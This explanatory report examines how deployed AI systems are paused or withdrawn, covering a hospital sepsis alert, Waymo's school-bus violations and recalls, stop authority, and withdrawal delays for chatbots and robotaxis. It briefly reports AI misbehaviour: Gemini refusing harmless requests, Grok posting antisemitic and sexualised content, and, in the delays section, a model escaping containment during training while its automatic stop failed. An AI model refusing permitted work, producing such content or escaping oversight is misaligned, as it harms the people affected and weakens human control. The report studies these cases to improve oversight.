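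Both studies also link recalls to weak evidence before launch. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. In the later study, by Ren and colleagues, 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with one. The link was much less certain after they adjusted for other differences between devices.

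These figures are of little use for judging tools like Michigan's alert. Devices that combine software with hardware had a 12.1% recall rate in the 2026 study, while software alone had 2.1%. Chen and colleagues list the causes that manufacturers gave for 162 recalls of AI devices. Software design accounts for 42% of the recalls, and 23% were still under investigation. None of the categories covers a change in patients, so a failure like Michigan's would be hard to find in the records even if it led to a recall.

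Many hospital models have also been outside this system. In 2026, the FDA cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis warning system, which the company calls the first FDA-cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it (CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*). Suchi Saria of Bayesian Health was the corresponding author of the 2021 letter about Epic's competing model. Clearance makes a manufacturer subject to the recall rules, but hospitals still have to notice locally when a change in their patients causes a problem.

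### Planned changes to a device

A manufacturer can agree on some future modifications to a model with the FDA in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, explains that the plan describes the modifications and how the manufacturer will make them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time.

Such a plan may shorten a withdrawal by speeding up the repair, but it doesn't oblige a hospital to keep using the tool in the meantime. It also lets the model change more often, so the hospital needs to record which version it is running and ask whether it can return to the previous one.

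The checklist recommends repeating all the original tests whenever the model changes. It also recommends finding the precise cause of a decline in performance before choosing a repair. That is sound advice, but a hospital can pause a harmful alert before anyone knows the cause, as Michigan did.

### Owners, review dates and limits

Most hospital procedures cover adopting a tool in more detail than withdrawing it. Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter*, for example, sets requirements for endorsing a tool but contains no procedure for switching one off. The committee endorses a tool only by unanimous vote of the members present, with at least six of nine departments represented. The tool must have a technical owner, and a new model may have to run in the background for six months before the committee decides whether staff should use it.

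The committee meets once a month, though it can schedule extra meetings. In 2020, less than a month passed between the first COVID-19 admission and the pause. A hospital that relied on the regular meeting could easily wait several weeks before pausing a failing tool. If it also required a unanimous vote to stop, one department could keep the tool running throughout the hospital.

Recent guidance is more specific about how to stop using a tool. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that each tool have a named clinical owner and an oversight body. Before launch, that body should approve who the tool is for, what staff must not use it for, how often to review it and which measurements to monitor. The hospital could then recalibrate the tool or restrict its use if false alarms or clinically important missed cases increase. *High Time for Pathology AI* calls for separate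 warning and stop thresholds, a rollback plan, and fresh validation where needed before a suspended tool returns.

For a sepsis alert, the owner might be a senior nurse who reviews it every three months and before any change to the records system. Passing the 12% warning limit could start an investigation within a day, and passing 18% could pause the alerts until the committee meets. The main advantage of these limits over error rates is that they can be checked without outcome data. Like other drift detectors, they can react to a harmless change, so the owner should also listen to staff.

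Technical problems in the computer system may also be early signs of decline. *Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems after launch and found that their performance declined gradually. The first sign was often poor calibration, meaning, for example, that patients with a stated risk of 10% no longer fell ill 10% of the time. The decline also tended to coincide with missing data and slow responses, which a hospital can track daily. The paper describes itself as a contribution to method rather than a definitive evaluation of those systems, so it is better evidence for what to monitor than for how often models fail.

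### How many hospitals monitor their models

Since 2020, it has become common for hospitals to report that they monitor their AI models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government brief, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 79% said they evaluated or monitored models after launch, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used the same survey and gives 58.1% as the share that monitored after launch, which appears to count only hospitals that monitored all or most of their models.

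The survey in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* covered checks on each hospital's own data, which makes the answers more useful because a vendor's national average can hide a local failure. But another 18% of hospitals said they didn't know whether they monitored their models. Such a hospital is unlikely to have a working threshold for switching a model off. The survey didn't measure how good the monitoring was, and only about half the hospitals responded, though the researchers weighted the results to allow for that.

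Hospital use of AI has since spread faster than the rules for it. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical notes. This software produces no alerts to count, so a hospital needs a different trigger for withdrawing it, such as a rise in the number of corrections doctors make to a sample of notes.

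Hospitals often make several groups responsible for evaluating AI. In the 2024 survey, 66% of hospitals using predictive AI said a dedicated committee was accountable for evaluating it, 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff. Nearly three quarters named more than one group, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers may notice more problems, but a nurse getting too many false alarms at night needs to know which of them can turn the alert off.

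## Who holds the decision to stop, and who should?

A nurse dealing with a failing alert may have to try several groups before finding one that can turn it off. Police officers, state agencies and judges can also step in with a robotaxi, but most of them can stop only part of the service.

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | Turn off a function, or keep cars off a road during a flood alert | Covers only what its designers chose to measure |
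| On-call staff | Pause a district or a function within minutes | May lack authority, or fear blame for a needless stop |
| Company safety committee | Restrict driving across the fleet | Has to meet and agree |
| Executives | Stop everything | Also answer for growth and revenue |
| Customers | Stop using or offering the service | Affects only their own use |
| Local officials | Move one car, issue tickets, ask for a pause | Often have no legal power over the whole service |
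| Regulators | Suspend a permit or order a recall | Powers vary by place, and much of the evidence belongs to the company |
| Courts | Order the company to stop | Somebody has to sue and bring evidence |

A business customer can have a lot of power to stop a system. Michigan's hospital could turn off Epic's sepsis alerts itself. Waymo's cars operate through a partnership with Uber in Austin and Atlanta (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Uber could therefore stop offering them at certain hours if its contract allows.

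Police officers can act fastest, but usually on only one car. An officer quickly moved a Waymo car that was blocking medics responding to a mass shooting in Austin, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). An officer who signals from a distance depends on the car's software to respond correctly, and Rivers reported that Waymo's cars didn't always stay stopped for police hand signals.

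### Waymo's two committees

At Waymo, urgent decisions go to the Field Safety Committee, which restricted freeway driving twice in 2026. According to a Waymo job advertisement, the person who leads the committee's meetings makes recommendations to senior leadership, including the chief executives. Waymo also runs a field safety programme that collects concerns from employees, riders and the public (Waymo, 2020), so a school district has a formal way to submit a complaint.

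The Safety Board is more senior and decides on recalls. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes it as a group of executives from the company's safety, engineering and product teams. New software also goes to the board for final approval before it reaches the fleet, according to slides by Waymo (2021).

Executives who approved a release know what tests it passed, which helps when the release goes wrong. But they may be slow to accept that they approved something defective, and product executives have a stake in keeping the cars on the road. The 2020 description includes no outside member who could offset these biases.

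Waymo has been more open about how it decides to launch than about how it decides to stop. It lists twelve criteria that guide its approval of a deployment and sets targets in advance for the remaining risk (Waymo, 2025). It doesn't appear to have published a similar list for withdrawing one.

### School buses in Austin

Waymo designs its cars to stay out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. Its software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while children could still be crossing, because its software had determined that the car was blocking the bus.

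| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo begins the release, which reaches most cars in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph, then passes a bus with its stop arm out |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports of a similar case |
| 30 October | The Field Safety Committee decides to send a hotfix, an update outside the normal schedule |
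| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix across the fleet |
| 20 November | The Austin school district demands that Waymo stop during bus hours |
| 1 December | A Waymo car has another incident with a bus that is loading children |
| 2 December | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E084 |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass two more Austin buses |

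Austin ISD (2025) demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. In the letter, the district's lawyers listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after a letter of 5 November in which, according to the district, Waymo said that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road.

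Waymo refused. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (WSMV, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). Waymo gave Reuters no reason for refusing (story carried by Claims Journal, 2025). A day later, it announced the recall and said its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

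The refusal was easier to defend on 20 November than it later became. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reported that the district's 19 videos run only to 14 November. Waymo didn't finish installing the hotfix until 17 November, so the cars in the five late violations may not have had it yet. If so, Waymo's mistake was to give the district the impression that the hotfix was already in place everywhere. The incident on 1 December was stronger evidence against the hotfix, because every affected car had it by then. On 19 December another car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus.

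### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The 12 January incident had a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car came towards a school bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. These findings are preliminary and come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

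The hotfix could not have prevented this, because the software had already stopped the car. A pause during bus hours would have prevented it, since 7:55 falls within the hours the district had named. Unlike a repair, a withdrawal can protect people from failures whose causes engineers have not yet found.

Other violations may also have been unrelated to the August release. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine since May 2025, and any from that spring would have come before the release.

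By 23 January the Austin district had documented 23 violations, four more than in November. Allowing for holidays, those four amount to roughly one every two weeks, compared with three every two weeks before. The numbers are small, but the hotfix seems to have helped without solving the problem.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to examine whether the earlier remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after 17 November 2025. The agency keeps the total confidential. Austin's figures show only a few such incidents by late January, so the rest probably happened later, in other cities, or without the district recording them. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a violation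 leads to a citation only if someone records it and the authorities act.

### Did Waymo consider going back?

In its report to NHTSA, Waymo does not mention reverting to the software that the cars ran before August. The company says the faulty behaviour appeared only with the August release, which makes the earlier version an obvious candidate for a rollback.

In its letter of 3 December, NHTSA (2025) told Waymo to state whether it had withdrawn the original software after each change, and whether new components could be swapped for earlier versions. It also requested documents on the processes that can lead Waymo to ground its fleet. No public reply had appeared by 5 December 2026. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, NHTSA asked the company the same questions about software versions, and the published text of Waymo's reply does not answer them.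 It is unclear whether Waymo rejected a rollback or never considered one.

Waymo finished installing the hotfix on 17 November. A rollback might have been finished almost three weeks earlier, on 29 October, the day before the committee approved the hotfix. This assumes that Waymo would have started the rollback on 17 October, when NHTSA opened its investigation, and installed the old version as gradually as it later installed the hotfix.

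Going back to the old version would have lost the August release's other improvements, and the old version may not have worked with later maps or other updates. Missy Cummings, quoted by The Verge Today, thought the incidents had "all the hallmarks of problems when you change architecture". If that is right, going back could have meant undoing a large part of the system. A pause near bus stops would have avoided these difficulties because it needed no change to the driving software.

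### Better than human drivers, or a known danger?

Waymo defends its cars by comparing them with the human drivers who would replace them. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, said the cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. The company said that none of the school bus incidents involved a collision and that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that human drivers in the United States illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car. If Waymo's cars are safer than those drivers, taking the cars off the road at school hours could put children in more danger.

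This is a serious argument, but it depends on a comparison that nobody outside Waymo can check. Before deciding on the recall, the Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the recall report gives no figures.

The district's records allow a rough comparison between Waymo's cars and the average driver. Its cameras now catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes by all drivers, according to School Transportation News. If that is an annual figure, Waymo's 1.5 violations a week would come to 54 over a 36-week school year, or about 0.8% of the total. Before the fix, Waymo's cars were therefore worse than the average driver if they accounted for less than 0.8% of all encounters with stopped school buses in Austin, and better if they accounted for more. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed to settle this,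 but the answer isn't public.

The district argued that it had evidence of a particular danger and that Waymo could remove that danger. Its police chief said in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* that people who care about students' safety should stop doing things they know are creating a risk. Children waiting for a bus also gain little from a robotaxi's convenience.

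The district added that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. "The Waymos were not learning," an official named Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026). The comparison is partly unfair, because Waymo's software drives far more than any one person and so has many more chances to break the law. But a ticket gives a human driver a reason to change, while every Waymo car can repeat a mistake until the company changes the software. At $300 each, 19 tickets would cost Waymo $5,700, too little to influence its decision.

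Waymo product manager Vishay Nihalani also conceded to Good Morning America that "just operating safely isn't enough" and that the cars had to follow the rules as well, though he said people shouldn't expect perfection. By that standard, a good crash record doesn't excuse passing a bus.

The dispute was hard to resolve partly because the district demanded so much. It asked Waymo to stop for 8 hours and 10 minutes of every school day, or 34% of the day, including both rush hours. A narrower restriction could have kept the cars off particular blocks only while a bus was due. If each bus arrived within a known ten-minute window twice a day, a block would be closed to Waymo's cars for 20 minutes, or 1.4% of the day. The district would have had to share its timetable, and late buses would have needed live tracking.

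Waymo could also have required any car that stops for a bus to wait until the bus has moved off, regardless of a remote worker's answer. This rule would have prevented the violation on 12 January. Cars would wait longer, however, and someone would occasionally have to call a supervisor when a bus had broken down.

NHTSA's notices on the flood and freeway recalls show that Waymo accepted restrictions of this kind in 2026 before it had a remedy. Those limits may have been less of a burden than stopping for eight hours a day in Austin would have been. But after the incident on 1 December, Waymo had good reason to adopt at least a narrow restriction near school buses, whether or not its cars were better than the average driver.

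### What the authorities could order

The federal government didn't order Waymo to stop either. On 24 November Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo by email whether it had stopped operating during the hours in the district's letter or planned to. The penalties in NHTSA's formal letter nine days later were for failing to answer. They were up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

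Under US vehicle law, NHTSA can order a recall after an investigation, but it must first give the company a chance to respond. If the company still refuses, the agency has to go to court. This process suits a faulty brake better than a fleet that may break the law again the next day. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told Blad that federal law sets safety standards for vehicles and leaves the states to regulate drivers. When software is the driver, an illegal pass is both a traffic offence and a possible defect, so each level of government can expect the other to act. The NTSB can investigate and recommend changes but cannot enforce them.

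Austin had little power of its own because a 2017 Texas law bars local governments from regulating driverless cars. A later law created a state authorisation that Texas can suspend, but companies didn't need one until 2026. The district could still have asked a judge for an emergency order. In January it was exploring "any and all legal recourse available".

California has more control because a driverless taxi company needs its permission to operate. The DMV approves the conditions in which the cars may drive, and the state's utilities commission approves the passenger safety plan, as Waymo's filing of January 2026 shows. The state can also withdraw its permission. It used this power over freeways in November 2026 and, more drastically, against Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, in 2023.

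On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It had determined that the cars were unsafe without a human driver, and it accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, but Cruise said it had shown officials the full video.

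Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024. The case shows how much power a permit gives a regulator, and how much the regulator depends on honest evidence from the company. It also shows why companies fear suspensions, which can do lasting damage even when meant to be temporary.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives companies the first duty to act. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses such a system to suspend its use if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that a person can interrupt it, for example with a stop button. If a provider fails to act, national authorities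 can restrict the system or take it off the market.

These duties matter more for a hospital model than for a robotaxi, because the Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to separate EU law. They were originally due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk systems and from August 2027 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. A hospital therefore can't assume that the law already obliges its supplier to withdraw a failing tool.

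Three proposals in the US Congress would let the government block dangerous AI models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by then. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had circulated its own draft, which would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk.

A court hearing protects a company from an official who acts on weak evidence or for political reasons. But it takes time, and "imminent" and "catastrophic" are both demanding tests. A model that leaked customers' data every day would probably meet neither. One compromise is to let an agency order a short stop, perhaps for 72 hours, and require it to persuade a judge before extending the stop.

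### Who is best placed to decide?

An automatic rule can stop a system in seconds, and on-call staff can stop it in minutes. Waymo's committee has restricted driving within a day. The DMV took about three weeks to suspend Cruise and five days to act on freeways in 2026. Urgent stops therefore have to come from inside the company, under limits it set in advance. Outside authorities matter most when the company has had time to act and hasn't.

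Knowledge of the failures is more evenly shared. Waymo has the cars' recordings and knows which software each one is running. The district had cameras on its buses, and by November it had counted 19 violations in Austin. Waymo's recall report lists 12 related citations. The figures measure different things, but the gap is a good reason for a company to collect outside evidence before concluding that a fix has worked.

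Each candidate also has something to gain or lose. A company loses fares when it stops, while other people bear part of the harm if it continues. But it also has a reputation to protect, and MacCarthy thought a company known for endangering schoolchildren would suffer "a terrible black eye". A school district has the opposite bias, because it loses nothing when passengers can't get a ride and gets no credit for crashes the robotaxis avoid. A regulator may also lean towards stopping, since people will blame it for a death more readily than for a cancelled service, unless it is under political pressure to support the industry.

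Public bodies usually have to give reasons, and a company can challenge their orders. Nobody could appeal against Waymo's decision to keep driving, and the company didn't have to explain it. A modest reform would require an operator to reply within two working days when a public body formally asks it to stop, and to include the number of relevant encounters and failures. Under this rule, Waymo could still have refused to stop, but everyone would have known whether its cars really were better than human drivers around school buses. If they weren't, a state agency would have had the evidence to overrule the company.

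AI developers' own policies leave similar gaps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies and found that eight set conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, while ten included some form of internal or outside oversight. The halting conditions apply when a model becomes dangerous before the right safeguards are ready. The policies give less guidance on who may withdraw a model that millions of people already use.

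### Many may stop, few may restart

Some industries let almost anyone stop work but let only a few people decide when to restart it. On many construction sites and oil rigs, any worker can stop work, but a supervisor has to approve the restart. At Toyota's factories, any worker can pull a cord to report a problem, and the line stops if a team leader doesn't deal with it within a short time.

The reasoning for letting anyone stop a system is that one person may see a danger that others miss. Suppose ten people are on shift at a robotaxi company, and each has an independent 30% chance of noticing a danger and acting on it. If any of them can stop the cars, the chance that somebody will is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97%. If only one of them has the authority, the chance is 30%.

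Letting more people stop the system also leads to more needless stops. If ten people on each of three daily shifts can stop it, and each does so needlessly once every 500 shifts, the company will have about 22 needless stops a year. The most easily alarmed person on duty effectively sets the threshold for stopping. This is related to what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, in which a group acts too often because any member can act alone, even if everyone means well.

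The company could require two people to agree before stopping the system. That cuts needless stops to about one every five years, but it also lowers the chance of stopping for a real danger from 97% to 85%. These figures assume that people judge independently. In practice people may all be looking at the same misleading screen, so the second person adds less protection than calculated.

It is usually better to let one person stop the cars immediately and have a second person review the decision quickly. If each review takes 30 minutes, 22 needless stops a year take the cars out of service for a total of 11 hours. If the cars have to wait 12 hours each time for a morning meeting, the total is 11 days. Limiting restarts to a few people is therefore practical only if those people are available at night. The company can also require more people for larger closures, so that one person on duty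 can close a district but closing a whole city takes two.

Staff who stop cars by honest mistake should not be penalised, or they will hesitate over the next real danger. The company also needs safeguards against malicious stops. In 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Someone who stole an employee's password could disable many more, and Baidu's outage in Wuhan showed that a hundred cars stopped in traffic are themselves a hazard. The command that many people can use should therefore make cars refuse new passengers, finish their trips and park. An immediate halt in the road should require stronger checks. The company should also record who gave each command and be sceptical of outside reports it can't confirm, since a rival or a prankster could falsely report a flood.

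On 12 January, the car stopped for the bus, but restarting it was too easy because one remote worker's wrong answer was enough to send it past. Asking a second worker to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus would take a few seconds and catch many such errors.

The conditions for restarting can also be too strict. The Austin district wanted Waymo to stay off the roads until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, but no driver, human or software, can guarantee that. A district could instead ask for 1,000 consecutive encounters with stopped school buses without an illegal pass, which by the rule of three would rule out a failure rate above about 0.3%. Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week across the country, so the company could collect that evidence quickly from other cities, provided their buses and streets were similar enough to Austin's.

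## How quickly have past withdrawals happened?

Operators have taken from a few hours to about six weeks to restrict an AI system after its first known failure. Waymo restricted its cars the same day floodwater carried one into a creek. In autumn 2026, however, it kept offering freeway rides for almost six weeks while some of its cars drove into closed lanes.

Software withdrawals have a mixed record on speed, though they ought to be faster than withdrawals of cars because a company can stop a chatbot without leaving vehicles in the road. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has had both a fast withdrawal and a slow one.

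### Grok's posts in July 2025

Grok answers people in public posts on the social network X as well as in private chats. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated the code behind the public account. The update brought back outdated instructions, according to a Grok team statement quoted by The Post Millennial. Grok then praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, as AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) reported. xAI said the instructions had led Grok to draw on existing X posts, including extremist ones.

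xAI said the faulty code ran for 16 hours, which would put its removal at about 3 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday 8 July. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that Grok's public account was frozen on Tuesday evening. If that means evening in New York, where 3 p.m. Pacific is 6 p.m., the two steps may have happened at about the same time. By 6:08 p.m. Pacific time, when Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) appeared, xAI had promised to remove the posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok published it.

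Half of the 16 hours fell between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. in California, when fewer staff were probably at work. If a company releases a change in the morning instead, its staff have a full working day to notice a fault and undo it.

Users could still talk to Grok privately throughout. Freezing only the public account was sensible if the fault affected only that account, as the team's statement suggests. But the freeze didn't remove existing posts, and AFP reported that X deleted only some of them, several hours after they appeared. xAI explained the cause late on Friday, four days after the update, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

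### Grok's images in January 2026

In late December 2025, people on X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the resulting images publicly, and some sexualised children. Reuters and other news organisations had reported this by about 2 January 2026.

xAI first restricted the function on 9 January, when it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. This changed who could use the function, but the fault lay in what Grok was willing to draw. Subscribers could still make the same pictures, and other people could still make them in Grok's separate app. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers. Reporters still managed to get such images from Grok afterwards.

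The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December. The figure is rough because the group extrapolated from a sample, but at that rate each day of delay added about 270,000 images. xAI could have switched off image editing as soon as the reports appeared and left it off while the company worked on a better filter.

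### Google's two image withdrawals

Google had done this with its Gemini chatbot two years earlier. It launched image generation in Gemini at the start of February 2024. Around 20 February, users began sharing historically inaccurate images, such as Black and Asian people in German uniforms from 1943. Google acknowledged the inaccuracies on 21 February and paused all images of people the next day, while Gemini continued to generate other images.

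Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. If the tuning was the same at launch, Gemini was probably producing the faulty images for almost three weeks before the complaints spread. Google then acted within a day or two, but took about six months to bring images of people back, at first only for paying users.

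Google's second withdrawal was faster. On 30 July 2026 it added an image generator to Google Earth, its online atlas of satellite and aerial pictures. Users could zoom in on a place, type a description and get a realistic picture of something that had never happened there. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports that its journalists easily made images of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and of floods around the US Capitol. Henk van Ess, the researcher who first wrote about the danger, tried four sensitive subjects, including a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza and a nuclear plant in Iran, and said the tool refused none of them.

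Google first defended the feature, pointing out that every image carried a hidden watermark that anyone could check for with another Google tool. Hours later it withdrew the feature because people were sharing images that appeared to break its rules, according to The National (2026). TechCentral.ie (2026) puts the withdrawal 24 hours after the launch.

The watermark was a weak safeguard because it helped only people who already suspected an image was fake. Jake Godin of Bellingcat, a group that investigates events using public images, told NPR that misinformation spreads faster and further than corrections. He also expected governments to dismiss genuine satellite images as fake more often. A visible label would have warned people who never check, though someone could crop it out.

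Google removed the generator only from Google Earth, so the withdrawal did not affect screenshots that people had already shared. Such fakes also remained possible. Earlier in 2026, Iranian media had carried false pictures of a damaged US base in Bahrain, apparently made by combining Google Earth images with Google's AI. The withdrawal did remove the one-click method, which Godin thought would multiply the fakes. Google plans to restore the feature with stricter safeguards, according to Android Authority's *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (2026).

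The feature's problems came to light quickly because journalists and researchers who use Google Earth to check the news tried it at once. Google could have tested the same few requests before launch.

### The delays compared

The table lists these cases alongside the others. Where a release introduced the fault, the delay is measured from the release date, because nobody knows exactly when the fault first did harm. This makes some delays look a little longer than they were.

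| Case | Measured from | First restriction or fix | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, San Antonio flood, April 2026 | Car entering floodwater on 20 April | Same day | Recall report: 16 days |
| Waymo, San Francisco flood, November 2026 | Start of a passenger's disrupted trip | About 2 hours | |
| Waymo, San Francisco blackout, 2025 | First blocked fire crew | 3 hours 35 minutes | Streets still blocked hours later |
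| Grok's posts, 2025 | Faulty update | 16 hours | Explanation: 4 days |
| Google Earth images, 2026 | Launch | About 1 day | |
| Waymo, Atlanta flood, May 2026 | Car stranded in water | About 1 day | Service resumed about a week later |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Start of rollout | Prompt change: 3 days | Rollback began: 4 days; finished: about 5 days |
| Waymo, freeway work zones, spring 2026 | First missed closure, 11 April | At least 9 days | All freeways: 38 days, or 1 day after the May cluster |
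| GLM-5.3 on Cloudflare, 2026 | Launch | 13 days | Access restored: 5 hours 40 minutes after removal |
| Grok's images, 2026 | First wave of requests, late December | About 2 weeks | Wider limit: about 3 weeks |
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | Launch | 3 weeks | Return: about 6 months after the pause |
| Cruise, 2023 | Pedestrian dragged | State suspension: 22 days | Nationwide stop: 24 days |
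| Michigan's sepsis alert, 2020 | First COVID-19 patient | 3 to 4 weeks | |
| Claude, two faults, 2025 | Fault introduced | 10 and 30 days | |
| Claude Code, three faults, 2026 | Fault introduced | 4, 15 and 34 days | |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | First known event | Hotfix decision: 38 days | Fully installed: 56 days; recall filed: 79 days |
| Waymo, freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | First listed entry, October | Up to 41 days | |

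Counting each Claude fault separately gives 20 delays. Six are about a day or less, and the median is about 12 days. These figures come from a handful of well-known cases, so they are a poor basis for forecasting the next one.

The fastest withdrawals followed failures that anyone could recognise on sight, such as a car in deep water or a chatbot praising Hitler. How easily a company could stop the system seems to have mattered less. Cloudflare could make a model private almost immediately, but it took 13 days to withdraw one because the leaking answers looked like ordinary ones.

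### Which delay was longest?

When a fault was hard to see, detecting it took most of the time before withdrawal. About 12 of the 13 days passed before anyone reported that Cloudflare's model was leaking data. With GPT-4o, about three of the five days passed before OpenAI was sure something was wrong.

In other cases the company had the evidence early but took time to decide what to do. Cruise had video of the dragging from the start, but it stopped its driverless cars nationwide only after California had suspended its permits. News reports about Grok's images appeared at least a week before the first restriction. Users objected soon after Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, but the company kept the lower default for 34 days. That delay is easier to excuse, because users could change the setting themselves and the harm was mostly worse code.

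Every stage of the school bus case was slow. NHTSA opened its investigation on day 25, Waymo decided on the hotfix 13 days later, and installing it took another 18 days. Installing it instantly would have cut the total only from 56 days to 38. A restriction near school buses might have taken effect within a day, as the flood restriction did.

Carrying out the withdrawal was the longest stage in the San Francisco blackout, when Waymo suspended rides in the early evening but still had hundreds of cars to clear from the streets. It can also be the longest stage when an automatic stop fails. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a training run within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged the alert three minutes later, but the automatic stop failed and the run continued for another two and a half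 hours until someone stopped it by hand.

Under a rule OpenAI announced in August, staff must pause a run immediately if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false (Fortune, 2026). The September run continued for about five times that long after the alert. An operator should therefore test its automatic stop regularly and make whoever acknowledges an alert responsible for checking that the system has stopped.

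### Did the failures come back?

A fast first restriction often failed to end the problem. Waymo's flood restriction took effect the same day, but a month later one of its cars drove into floodwater in Atlanta. Waymo finished installing its school bus hotfix on 17 November 2025, and the next recorded incident in Austin came 14 days later. Grok's image restrictions could be bypassed from the start.

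Waymo's first restriction on freeway driving may have been too narrow. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving in Phoenix after the April failures there. If the restriction applied only there, it didn't cover the seven cars that entered work lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May. But InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes a passage of the recall report that doesn't limit the restriction to Phoenix, so The American Bazaar may have inferred that limit.

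Waymo would have had some excuse for a local restriction, because the missed ramp signs in April didn't clearly predict the May failures. Stopping freeway driving everywhere in April would have prevented all seven entries, but passengers in every other city would have lost about four weeks of freeway rides. The wider restriction still looks like the better choice because of the danger to road workers, at least until Waymo knew why its cars had missed the signs.

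Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that by November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles was citing "recurring incursions by its [Waymo's] vehicles into active construction zones". The first missed closure was on 11 April, and the state's order took effect seven months later, on 11 November. Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for only about five weeks of that time. The time to the first restriction is therefore a poor measure of success on its own, and an operator should also record when the last failure happened.

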